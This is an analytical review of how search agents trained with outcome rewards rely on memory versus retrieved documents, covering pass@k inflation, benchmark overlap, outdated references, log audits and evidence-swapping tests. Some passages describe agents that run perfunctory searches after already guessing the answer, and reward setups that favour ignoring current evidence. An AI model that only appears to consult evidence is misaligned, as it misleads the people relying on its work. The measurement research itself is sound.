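Fan and colleagues sampled far more answers, 1,024 per question, from models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used a prompt close to Search-R1's but connected no search engine. In this setup, which they call self-search, the model writes a query, writes the search results from memory, and continues to an answer.

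With 1,024 samples per question, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 81.2% of TriviaQA and 87.2% of Bamboogle correctly at least once. The Bamboogle figure is two and a half times the model's pass@1 on that benchmark. The table shows pass@k in per cent, averaged over six question sets (the usual seven without PopQA).

| Model | k = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 38.0 | 48.6 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 67.8 |
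| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.2 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.6 | 30.4 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 53.8 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4 | 36.1 | 45.8 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 60.8 |

Fan and colleagues are partly right that language models hold a great deal of world knowledge that a single answer doesn't reveal, but pass@1024 greatly overstates what an agent could use. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of appearing among 1,024 samples. The scorer then identifies it by checking against the reference answer, which no deployed agent has. The two Llama models are almost ten points apart at one sample and less than three apart at 1,024. It seems unlikely that the smaller model stores nearly as much as one nine times its size, so the gap probably narrows because large values of $k$ reward varied guesses.

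The problem is clearest for questions with few possible answers. One HotpotQA question asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality, and the reference answer is yes. Fan and colleagues print two rollouts. In one, the model invented a document describing Derrickson as Canadian and answered no. In the other, it wrote that both men were American and answered yes. With these two samples, the question counts as solved because only one has to be correct. Random guessing would pass a yes/no question 50% of the time at $k = 1$, 94% at $k = 4$ and almost always at $k = 1{,}024$.

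The curve that Fan and colleagues fit to their results has the same flaw. They model the share of questions solved within $k$ samples as $c \approx \exp(a k^b)$, with $a = -1.263$ and $b = -0.183$ for Llama-3.1-8B. Because $a$ and $b$ are both negative, $c$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so the formula predicts that the model will eventually solve every question, even those it has no information about. The measured scores are already dropping below the curve at 1,024 samples (67.8% against a fitted 70.2%).

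Fan and colleagues used majority voting to test whether a model gives an answer it knows more often than any other. They took the most frequent of $k$ answers as the model's choice and found that adding more samples brought only marginal gains. They suggest that the same wrong answers may recur across samples and win the vote.

Closed-book accuracy and pass@k at a small $k$ are the useful measures for predicting how an outcome reward will affect training. Llama-3.1-8B answers 38% of questions correctly at least once in four samples, and 43% in eight. So if every rollout answered from memory, roughly four in ten groups of five rollouts would contain a rewarded answer.

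### Closed-book training against Search-R1

Fan and colleagues also trained models on self-search alone, without showing them any retrieved documents. They used GRPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the same datasets as Jin and colleagues. Answers in the right format received full reward if correct and 0.1 if wrong. They compared these models with Search-R1 agents that they trained on Wikipedia and tested with Google Search. The table gives exact match in per cent for the instruction-tuned self-search models and the better of two Search-R1 versions.

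| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B, self-search | Llama-3.1-8B, Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B, self-search | Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48.0 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 43.4 |
| TriviaQA | 62.6 | 62.6 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| HotpotQA | 34.4 | 40.0 | 26.0 | 31.2 |
| MuSiQue | 24.2 | 25.0 | 11.8 | 18.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.2 | 37.8 | 31.0 | 35.2 |
| Bamboogle | 54.4 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 27.8 |
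| Average | 43.1 | 40.4 | 30.2 | 36.2 |

With Llama, the model that answered from memory beat Search-R1, which used a search engine. Fan and colleagues present this as evidence that self-search outperforms training with external search. But the lead depends on Bamboogle, and without that benchmark Search-R1 is slightly ahead, at 41.3 against 40.9. Search-R1's Bamboogle score of 36.1% is not possible on the full set of 125 questions if each is marked right or wrong. It does match 26 out of 72, so the two models may have been tested on different questions. Search-R1 was also tested with a search engine it had not trained on.

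With Qwen2.5, the family used in most search-agent research, Search-R1 was well ahead. Giving the self-search models a real search engine afterwards helped Qwen but hurt Llama. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 30.2 to 47.9 with up to three real searches, while Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 43.1 to 35.5. A trainer therefore can't assume that a closed-book result for one model family holds for another, even at a similar size and on the same questions.

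The choice of questions matters as much. On questions like those in SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, a model earns almost no reward by answering from memory. Fan and colleagues drew 200 questions from the set. Llama-3.1-8B answered 7.0% of them correctly after self-search training and 35.0% once it had real search results. Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.0% to 51.0%.

### Closed-book scores of current agents

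Harder benchmarks also have this problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent large models without tools on four of them. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require long browsing, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. GAIA tests general assistants that use tools, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) collects difficult academic questions from experts. Each model answered each question four times, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

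Over the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 without tools ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with a mean of 38.9%. Kimi K2.6 had the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, on BrowseComp. Adding tools raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 started at 44.5% on BrowseComp and gained 28.5 points, so the model that answered fewer questions from memory gained more from searching.

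Those gains are differences between pass@4 scores, which is the right comparison. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 reached 73.0% on BrowseComp by pass@4 but 60.4% when averaged over its four answers. Comparing a closed-book pass@4 with an ordinary benchmark score would therefore exaggerate how much memory contributes.

*LiveBrowseComp* describes the closed-book score as a conservative proxy for what a model knows, and adds that it "does not prove memorization". The word "conservative" is doubtful, because the prompt told models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, and pass@4 gives them four attempts at each question. Models can also work out some HLE answers by reasoning rather than recall, which would explain why tools added only 5.8 to 9.0 points on HLE for three of the models.

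Comparisons between the models also need care, because DeepSeek answered with extended reasoning switched off, whereas Seed 2.0 ran at high reasoning effort. DeepSeek's low closed-book score may partly reflect the lack of extended reasoning.

MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score on BrowseComp, even though it has 230 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Broader general knowledge is unlikely to explain this. Earlier exposure to BrowseComp's questions, or to close imitations of them, is at least as plausible, though the study provides no direct evidence either way.

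### Questions the model has already met

A model can answer a test question correctly without tools for four reasons. It may have seen the question in its pretraining text, the mostly web text it first learned from. The question may be a near copy of one in the training set. The model may have learned about the subject from other text, or it may have guessed.

Developers check whether test questions appear in the pretraining text by searching it for runs of consecutive words or word fragments, called n-grams, that also occur in a question. *GLaM* (2021), on an early large model from Google, found such a match for 2,121 of the 11,313 TriviaQA questions, or 19%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on the family that includes Llama-3.1-8B, reports that the same kind of check, with runs of eight, flagged 52% of Natural Questions, but the flagged questions seemed to have virtually no effect on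 the overall score.

A match is weak evidence because the matching text may contain the question without its answer, or only a stock phrase. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool that finds exact matches in web-scale text and retrieves the surrounding document. A language model then sorts the matches by whether the answer appears exactly as in the benchmark, in ordinary prose, or not at all. Most of the matches included both the question and the exact answer. The Llama result suggests that exposure mattered little for Natural Questions, but the same cannot be assumed for other models or benchmarks.

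Exposure to test questions during reinforcement learning can matter more. Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama directly on the test questions, using its own majority votes as labels instead of the reference answers. Its closed-book score averaged 56.1% over the six sets, compared with 35.2% after ordinary self-search training. Connecting Google Search barely changed the score, to 54.5%. They found that models trained this way relied too heavily on what they already knew and did not adapt easily to real search.

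Overlap between training and test sets is a much older problem. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined 1,000 test questions from each of several datasets. For each question, annotators read up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found duplicates for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA. Most duplicates differed by a word or two. For instance, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in the test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the training set. The answers to 63.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions and 71.7% in TriviaQA also appeared somewhere in the training set.

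Lewis and colleagues then split the scores of existing systems by type of overlap. The table gives exact-match scores, in per cent, on Natural Questions for two models that answered from memory and one, FiD, that read 100 retrieved documents.

| System | All questions | Duplicate in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
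| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| FiD, with retrieval | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART could do almost nothing except repeat what it had learned from the training questions. A program that returned the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7, slightly better than BART. The lack of overlap does not explain the whole decline, because questions with novel answers also tend to be about more obscure subjects. But the system that could read documents declined far less than the two that could not.

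Jin and colleagues trained and tested Search-R1 on Natural Questions, so the overlap between training and test questions applies to their results too. Its effect is probably smaller than it was for BART and T5 in 2020. Those models were trained to reproduce the reference answers, whereas an agent trained with an outcome reward is told only whether its attempt was right. It can learn the answer to a training question only if some rollout produces that answer first. However, modern models may have already seen the whole training set, including the answers, in web data.

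### Shortcuts and lucky guesses

General knowledge goes further on multi-hop questions than their design suggests, because many of them need only one fact. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) draws its evidence from HotpotQA. In its original form, this dataset gives ten paragraphs with each question, two of which together hold the necessary facts. A reader model that looked at each paragraph in isolation, and so could not combine two of them, scored 67 F1, close to the best systems of the time. People who saw only one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82, compared with 87 for people who saw both.

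The team then sorted 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph leads to the next, by what made them easy:

- 27 did need two steps.
- 35 were easy only because the other paragraphs were poor decoys. One asks which government position an actress held, and just one actress in the ten paragraphs held any.
- 26 contained more clues than necessary. One asks for the industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
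- 8 asked for a single fact outright, and the remaining 4 had faulty answers.

The HotpotQA developers had themselves put the single-step share at about 6% (*HotpotQA* (2018)).

A search agent does not receive the ten paragraphs, so the poor decoys no longer help, and the second and third reasoning steps may become necessary again. Min and colleagues found that their one-paragraph reader dropped to an F1 score of about 38 when it had to search all of Wikipedia. But the 34 questions with surplus clues or a single fact stay easy whichever documents the agent searches, and they are also easier to answer from memory. If a model has a 60% chance of recalling any given fact, it answers a one-fact question 60% of the time and a two-fact question only 36% of the time.

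Guessing works best on comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" These made up 20% of a sample of 100 harder HotpotQA training questions. If a fifth of the questions in a test set have two possible answers each, a model that guesses at random on them gains 10 points of closed-book accuracy and almost 19 points at pass@4. Min and colleagues' reader, which could not compare two paragraphs, scored 54 F1 on comparisons of this kind, a score they describe as near chance.

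A correct answer with plausible reasoning may still be a guess. One self-search model was asked whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera. It wrote a note that wrongly placed Dictyosperma, a palm, in the asparagus family, then correctly answered yes.

### When memory is newer than the documents

A correct answer from memory can be marked wrong when the benchmark's reference answers are out of date. Natural Questions includes a question about when Philadelphia last won the Super Bowl, with "Super Bowl LII" and "2017" as the reference answers. The Philadelphia Eagles won again in February 2025, so a model that gives the 2025 win from memory gets no credit.

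*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is by taking questions whose answers change over time and comparing each reference answer with what could be found on the web in July 2025. The reference was outdated for 24.2% of these time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37.1% in TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-7B gave a current answer that was scored as wrong against the old reference on 12.4% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 24.1%. These figures are approximate, because a manual check found the web answers accurate about 90% of the time, and they cover only questions whose answers change.

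A 2018 Wikipedia snapshot agrees with these old references. An agent that searches it reads that the Eagles last won Super Bowl LII and earns the reward, while an agent that remembers their 2025 win gets zero. Closed-book accuracy then understates what the model knows, and the gain from search looks larger than it would with current references. Old passages also override newer memories. Jiang and colleagues showed this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that come with a passage. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the references, but with the passage, it matched the references 12.2 points more often.

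Replacing the snapshot with a live search engine reverses the incentive. An agent that answers from this year's page now loses the reward, while one that recites "2017" from memory earns it. Combining live search with old question sets therefore rewards ignoring the evidence on every question whose answer has changed. The same mismatch may have lowered Search-R1's score in Fan and colleagues' comparison, where it was given Google results and graded against old reference answers.

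### Telling the sources apart

Overlap with the training set is the easiest of the four to identify, because the trainer has both the training set and the benchmark. The trainer can match answers automatically to get a shortlist, and a person can read the candidate questions, as Lewis and colleagues' annotators did. Reporting accuracy separately for questions with and without a duplicate takes little extra work.

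Repeated sampling can distinguish recall from guessing on open-ended questions. If a model has learned the answer, most of its samples are correct, whereas guesses vary and include the right answer only once or twice. This does not work for two-option questions, where a model that habitually names the more famous person can appear to have learned the answer. For these, it helps to ask the opposite question as well, because a model that has learned who was born first can also identify who was born second, while one that guesses at random each time gets both right only a quarter of the time.

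Without the pretraining text, nobody can reliably tell whether a model memorised a test question or is answering from general knowledge. Alibaba has released the weights of its Qwen2.5 models but not their pretraining text, so researchers can't settle this for the models used in most search-agent experiments. When the text is available, finding a benchmark question in it shows that the model could have learned the answer from the benchmark, but the same fact may also appear in many other places in the text.

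The reward is the same whether the model draws on general knowledge or a memorised benchmark answer, but the difference matters for predicting performance in use. General knowledge of architects, unlike a memorised benchmark answer, will help with the next question about an architect. Trainers who need to rule out both can use questions about events later than the model's training data.

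## Counting skipped, repeated and invalid searches in the logs

A closed-book test measures what a model could answer from memory, while the agent's logs record whether it searched, what it typed and what came back. A short script can sort thousands of rollouts this way, so a log audit is the easiest check on a trained agent. The results of published audits seem to conflict, however. Some found agents that skip or botch their searches, while others found agents that search even when they don't need to.

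### Sorting the rollouts

*Beyond Outcome Reward* defines three faults that a script can find.

- No search: the agent answers without calling the search tool, which is a skipped search.
- Duplicate queries: the agent sends the same query more than once in a rollout.
- Invalid search: at least one search call is malformed, for instance because a closing marker is missing, or its query is blank or only punctuation.

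A rollout is clean if it has no skipped, repeated or invalid searches. The same rollout can contain both repeated and invalid searches, so the script should record each fault separately. If the agent's only search call is malformed, the rollout counts as an invalid search rather than a skipped one, because the agent did try to search. The log doesn't show whether a question needed outside information, so the script will count a correct answer from memory as a fault even when the prompt allows it.

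The next step is to cross these categories with retrieval recall and exact match.

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer appears in the retrieved text | The agent read the answer or remembered it | Ignored evidence, a misreading, or a right answer in the wrong form |
| Reference answer does not appear | Memory, a guess, or a passage that words the answer differently | The search failed and memory did not help |

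The most useful rollouts for detecting answers given from memory are the correct ones whose retrieved text lacks the reference answer. Yes/no questions need separate treatment because passages that settle the question rarely contain the word "yes". Very short answers, such as a single digit, cause the opposite problem because they can appear in almost any passage.

### Flawed and clean rollouts

The experiments with this scheme used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, trained with GRPO and an exact-match reward. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the search engine came from Search-R1. The table gives results on the usual seven test sets, in per cent.

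| | 3B, flawed | 3B, clean | 7B, flawed | 7B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | 43.23 | 64.48 | 37.43 | 67.92 |
| Exact match | 19.78 | 52.04 | 17.4 | 56.90 |

At least one fault occurred in 23.36% of the 3B agent's rollouts. Among its recall failures, meaning rollouts that never retrieved a reference answer, the share was 33.3%. For the 7B agent, 19.58% of recall failures had a fault. If $x$ is the share of all its rollouts that were flawed, then

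$$\frac{62.57\,x}{62.57\,x + 32.08\,(1-x)} = 0.1958$$

which gives $x \approx 0.11$. The larger agent therefore made these mistakes about half as often.

The exact-match scores are not quite consistent. Clean rollouts made up 76.64% of the 3B agent's total and scored 52.04%, so they alone would contribute 39.9 points to its overall score, but the paper reports an overall score of 36.0. The recall figures do combine to the reported 59.5%, so the two exact-match scores being compared probably come from a different calculation, and the 32-point gap between them is only a rough guide.

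*Beyond Outcome Reward* overstates the evidence from these gaps that an exact-match reward fails to teach good searching. One reason is that a rollout without a search retrieves nothing, so its recall is zero by definition. If 33% of the 3B agent's flawed rollouts skipped the search, the other 67% would have a recall of 64.5%, the same as the clean ones, and the whole recall gap would come from the definition. For the 7B agent, this would be true if 45% of the flawed rollouts skipped the search.

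The same fact limits how common skipped searches can be. Since 43.23% of the 3B agent's flawed rollouts retrieved a reference answer, at most 56.77% of them, or 13% of all its rollouts, can have skipped the search. For the 7B agent, the limit is about 7% of all rollouts. The true shares are probably lower, because many rollouts with duplicate or malformed queries must also have failed to find the answer.

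Faults appear in 23% of the 3B agent's rollouts, so they would appear in 23% of its recall failures even if faults and failure were unrelated. The observed rate is modestly higher, at 33%. A script that checks for faults would find nothing wrong in the other two-thirds of the failures.

Hard questions may also cause both the search fault and the wrong answer. An agent may well repeat a query when it is stuck on an obscure question, but it has no reason to when its first query finds the answer. Suppose an agent gets 70% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, whether or not it repeats a query, and that it repeats a query on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. Over 100 questions of each kind, 60 rollouts contain a repeat, and 17 of those (28%) are correct. Of the 140 rollouts without a repeat, 73 (52%) are correct. The audit shows a 24-point gap in accuracy even though the repeats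 did no harm.

Real repeats must do some harm, because the same query returns the same three passages and uses up one of the agent's few searches. In one experiment, the team subtracted 0.2 from the reward of any rollout with a fault during the first stage of the paper's own training method, which rewards retrieval. This cut the share of flawed rollouts at the end of that stage from 14.6% to 5.1%, but the finished agent scored 0.347 on exact match, against 0.363 without the penalty. The test is weak because the agent trained without the penalty also ended with few flawed rollouts (7.0%), but it gives no sign that the faults were causing most of the wrong answers.

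A fairer audit would compare flawed and clean rollouts of the same question to remove the effect of difficulty. GRPO already samples five rollouts per question, so a trainer has the necessary logs.

### Agents that search on every question

Lin and colleagues audited the model's decisions about whether to search by comparing them with a "search not needed" label, which marks questions the model can answer from memory. They treated that label as the positive class.

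| | Memory gives the right answer | Memory gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answered directly | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): it skipped a search it needed |
| Agent searched | False negative (FN): it made an unnecessary search | True negative (TN) |

Their decision F1 combines precision, the share of direct answers that were right, with recall, which here means the share of "search not needed" questions that the agent answered directly:

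$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The published Search-R1 agent always searched, so it had no true or false positives. It had 27.6% false negatives and 72.4% true negatives, and its decision F1 was therefore 0.

That score of zero exaggerates the fault, because F1 leaves out true negatives, which here are the 72.4% of questions on which the agent was right to search. An agent that never searched and answered 27.6% of the questions correctly would have a precision of 27.6%, a recall of 100% and a decision F1 of 43%. The paper's table gives 27.6 for a model of this kind, which is its precision, not its F1. This agent would still answer fewer questions correctly than Search-R1, which scored 39.4% on exact match. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret. It averages the success rate on questions that need a search and the success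 rate on questions that don't, so an agent that always searches scores 50%.

Lin and colleagues also trained Search-R1 agents from two instruction-tuned models of 3 billion parameters. They chose the training questions so that half were easy, meaning the untrained model answered them correctly from memory in at least five of ten attempts. The Qwen2.5 agent still searched on virtually every test question. The Llama-3.2 agent skipped the search on only 1.1% of the questions it could have answered from memory. Training on many familiar questions didn't teach either agent to skip searches when there was no penalty for searching.

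The Qwen agent searched almost as consistently outside the quiz benchmarks. It searched on 97% of queries paired with malicious documents and on 98.5% of unanswerable questions.

### Unnecessary searches, one step at a time

Whole rollouts are a coarse unit for multi-hop questions, because an agent may need to search for one fact and already know the next. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audited individual steps of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, a similar agent from the same period. Both agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on questions from the four multi-hop sets.

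A language model, QwQ-32B, split each log into steps. For each step with a search, the team cut the log off just before the query and added a sentence in which the agent says it will answer from its own knowledge. If the agent then gave the same answer as it had after searching, they counted the search as unnecessary. By this measure, 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's were unnecessary.

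Those percentages don't measure parametric memory, because the agent could still see the passages from its earlier searches and may have read the answer there. For the same reason, a repeated query would almost always count as unnecessary. The test also checks only whether the two answers agree, so a search counts as unnecessary even when the agent gives the same wrong answer before and after it.

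For steps without a search, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer and counted the agent as wrong if it disagreed. Search-R1 was wrong in 33.98% of these steps and R1-Searcher in 63%. In rollouts where R1-Searcher made no search at all, its error rate was over 72%, roughly what one would expect of a 7-billion-parameter model answering multi-hop questions from memory. Wu and colleagues call all these errors under-searching, meaning that the agent should have searched and didn't, but some must be errors of reasoning or reading that another search would not have fixed. Search-R1's error rate rose to 48.70% in rollouts with four searches, where the agent had already retrieved plenty of text.

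Comparing the number of searches with the number of steps a question needs gives similar results. On MuSiQue, which records the number of steps, Search-R1 searched more often than necessary on 51.2% of questions and less often on 8.8%. It answered 31% of questions correctly when the two numbers matched, 17% when it searched more and 20% when it searched less. It probably made the extra searches on questions where its earlier queries had failed.

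The measured share of unnecessary searches depends heavily on the test. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, replaced the earlier method because the added sentence could clash with the agent's train of thought. The new test gave the model each query as a standalone question and asked another model whether the answer matched the conclusion the agent had drawn after searching. By this test, only 3.8% to 8.4% of searches were unnecessary in agents trained on outcome and format alone.

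The two tests also differed in their questions, prompts and judges, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Two likely causes are that the later test removed the earlier passages and that a search query, often a few keywords, makes a poor question for a language model. If both contributed, the earlier test overstates what the agents remembered and the later one understates it.

Mixing the two tests also distorts the paper's main claim about efficiency. According to the abstract, the new training method cut unnecessary searches from over 27% in earlier agents to 2.3%. On the later test, the comparable agent without the new reward was already at 5.2%, and the results table gives 4.3% for the new method.

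### Why the audits differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the audits count different things. Decision F1 records only whether the agent searched, so an agent that sends the same query three times on every question scores the same as one that searches well. The 3B agent in *Beyond Outcome Reward* had faults in 23% of its rollouts, but it could still have searched on nearly every question. Some disagreement remains, because the paper lists skipped searches among that agent's faults, whereas Lin and colleagues found almost no skipped searches.

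Model size, starting point or training algorithm could explain the difference. The published Search-R1 agent started from a 7-billion-parameter base model, while the agents in *Beyond Outcome Reward* started from instruction-tuned models. The later study by Wu and colleagues allows some comparisons. The table gives percentages for their agents trained only on outcome and format rewards.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Searches judged unnecessary | Steps without a search judged wrong |
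|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | PPO | 3.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | PPO | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | GRPO | 8.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | PPO | 7.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | GRPO | 5.2 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | PPO | 7.3 | 57.6 |

The larger Qwen agents made fewer errors when they didn't search, which fits the lower rate of faults in the 7B agent of *Beyond Outcome Reward*. The agents trained with PPO also made fewer, and the base model did slightly better than the instruction-tuned one. But an agent could have a high error rate while hardly ever skipping a search, so these rates don't explain why one agent skips more often than another.

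The Qwen agent that Lin and colleagues retrained is evidence against all three explanations. It used the same starting model, algorithm, group size, learning rate and retriever as the 3B agent in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. It searched practically every time and scored higher, averaging 38.1% on exact match against the other agent's 33.6%.

When Lin and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per search from the reward for a correct answer, the 3B Qwen agent's average fell from 1.64 to 0.77 searches per question, and its exact match fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. A penalty of 0.25 lowered these to 0.67 searches and 32.1%. With the smallest penalty, 64% of the answers the agent gave without searching were wrong. Asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, it answered Alexander McQueen without searching, while the agent trained without a penalty searched and correctly answered Christian Louboutin. The penalized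 agents' prompt also included an instruction to make every search count, which may account for part of these drops.

A search penalty can't explain the faults in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, though, because its exact-match reward didn't include one. One possible cause is the length of training. Lin and colleagues trained for six passes over 8,192 questions in batches of 512, or about 96 updates. *Beyond Outcome Reward* scheduled 1,005 updates and tested the last model saved before performance collapsed. A longer run gives an agent more time to develop bad habits, and an agent saved shortly before a collapse may already be producing malformed calls. This is conjecture, as neither team tested how the length of training affects skipped searches.

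Training settings can change how often an agent skips searches. Lin and colleagues trained an agent with the IKEA reward, which favours fewer retrievals, using two sets of settings. With the original IKEA paper's settings, the agent answered without searching on 8% of the questions it could have answered from memory. With their own settings, which included a higher learning rate and a much shorter warm-up, it did so on more than half. An audit of one trained agent is therefore a poor guide to another, even when the reward is the same.

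### Memory answers in clean logs

An agent may answer from memory even when its log is clean. In the perfunctory search for Jørn Utzon's birthplace, the agent named Copenhagen before it searched, but the rollout counts as clean because its only query was well formed. If a retrieved passage had mentioned Copenhagen as the site of a church he designed, the rollout would also have counted as a retrieval success.

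A multi-hop rollout can hide a skipped step in the same way. Suppose an agent is asked where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. It searches for the architect, reads that he was Utzon, and then supplies his birthplace from memory. The log has one valid query and no repeats. Wu and colleagues note that logs in the Search-R1 format don't mark such steps, because the agent's recollections are mixed with its comments on the last passage and its plans for the next search.

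A simple script can also check whether the final answer appears in the agent's own reasoning or queries before the first passage that contains it. This would flag the perfunctory search above, but it would miss an agent that did not write down its guess. Agents rarely explain why they search. Lin and colleagues had two language models read the 3B Search-R1 agent's logs for 500 questions from Natural Questions, and the models found that the agent explicitly assessed its own knowledge in only about 7% of the logs.

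The check also flags agents that search for good reason. An agent may write down a guess and search to test it, ready to drop it if the passage contradicts it. If the passage confirms the guess, the log looks the same as that of an agent that would have kept its guess whatever it read. Telling the two apart requires an experiment that changes what the passage says.

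## Testing whether retrieved documents change the answer

To find out whether a retrieved passage influenced an answer, a tester can alter or replace the passage, run the agent again, and see whether the answer changes. This is called evidence perturbation. Evidence blocking leaves the search tool working but removes every document that supports the correct answer.

The results are easier to interpret when compared with two idealised agents. A memory-driven agent answers from its weights regardless of what it retrieves. An evidence-driven agent gives the answer that the passages support, and declines to answer if they support none. Many real agents instead take a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage.

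### Three ways to interfere with the evidence

**Unrelated text.** The mildest intervention removes relevant information without adding any. The tester takes a finished rollout and finds the passages the agent cited or, for an agent like Search-R1 that doesn't cite, the passages that contain its answer. The tester replaces them with text of similar length from an unrelated question, keeping the order and the markers, and lets the agent continue from there. The tester also needs to replace these passages in later search results, because the agent may retrieve them again.

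One test replaces the passages an agent retrieves with irrelevant ones. If the question is where Jørn Utzon was born and the new passages are about beetles, an agent that relies on memory still answers Copenhagen, while one that relies on evidence searches again and finally reports that it found nothing. But an agent that normally reads its passages, and turns to memory only when a search fails, would also answer Copenhagen. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the agent could answer without the original passages, but not that it ignored them. Changed answers need a control too, because an agent that samples its output sometimes changes its answer by chance. Rerunning it a few times with the original passages shows how often this happens.

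**A swapped answer.** This test puts the passage and the model's memory in conflict.

1. Choose a question for which the retrieved passages state the reference answer.
2. Pick a false answer of the same kind that a reader would find plausible. For Utzon, Odense would do, since it is another Danish city.
3. Replace "Copenhagen" with "Odense" in every retrieved passage, along with giveaways such as "the Danish capital", and change nothing else.
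4. Let the agent continue, making the same edit in anything it retrieves later.
5. Count "Odense" as an answer from the documents, "Copenhagen" as an answer from memory, and anything else as neither.

If a retrieved passage is edited to say Odense instead of Copenhagen, an agent answering from memory says Copenhagen and an agent using the passage says Odense. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of loading documents into a model's weights, scores answers about edited passages by the same rule, and edits only facts that the model gets right without the document. It also makes pairs of documents that differ only in one invented value, so a model that gives a different answer for each copy must have used the document.

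The edit in step 3 should be small. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for regenerating whole passages, because this can change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the path of reasoning. A model might then score lower only because the new passage is harder to read.

A tester can block the evidence by removing everything that supports the answer from the document collection before the agent starts. Finding all of it takes most of the effort. *EchoSpec* masks the main passage, queries the retriever with the question, the answer and that passage, and keeps masking passages until none of the rest mention the answer. The agent then runs from the beginning with a search tool that looks normal.

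If the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, an agent that answers from memory should score about the same as it does without search, while one that relies on the documents should decline to answer and score about zero. Wrong answers also score zero, so the tester has to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### A worked example with 100 questions

When an agent keeps its answer after the retrieved passages are altered, the tester can conclude little unless they know whether the model could have produced that answer without searching. In an invented example, an agent answers 100 questions correctly, each after retrieving a passage that contains the answer. Without the search tool, it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The tester then replaces the answers in the passages with different ones and reruns the agent.

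| | Answer kept | Answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book right | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Closed-book wrong | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

On 54 questions the agent didn't know the answer and its answer changed with the passage. This is the behaviour a trainer hopes for.

For the 6 questions below the 24, the agent kept an answer that it couldn't give without tools, which is odd. The tester may have missed a passage, or the model may have given an unlucky sample in the closed-book test. Either way, the agent keeps about 10% of its answers for reasons other than a reliable memory.

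Some of the 24 kept answers in the first row will have the same causes. Let $m$ be the share of the 40 familiar questions on which the agent would stick to its memory. If the other causes affect the remaining questions at the same 10% rate, then

$$0.6 = m + 0.1\,(1 - m)$$

which gives $m \approx 0.56$, or about 22 questions. Roughly 22 of the agent's 100 correct answers did not depend on what it retrieved.

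On the last 16 questions, the agent could answer correctly from memory but abandoned that answer after reading a false passage. That may please a developer whose agent will search hospital records, but it should worry one whose agent will read the open web, where some pages are malicious.

The overall rate of kept answers, 30%, is a poor summary because it depends on the mix of questions. Given 80 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, the same agent would keep 48 + 2 = 50 answers without changing its behaviour. The two rows should be reported separately.

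### Blocking the evidence on BrowseComp-Plus

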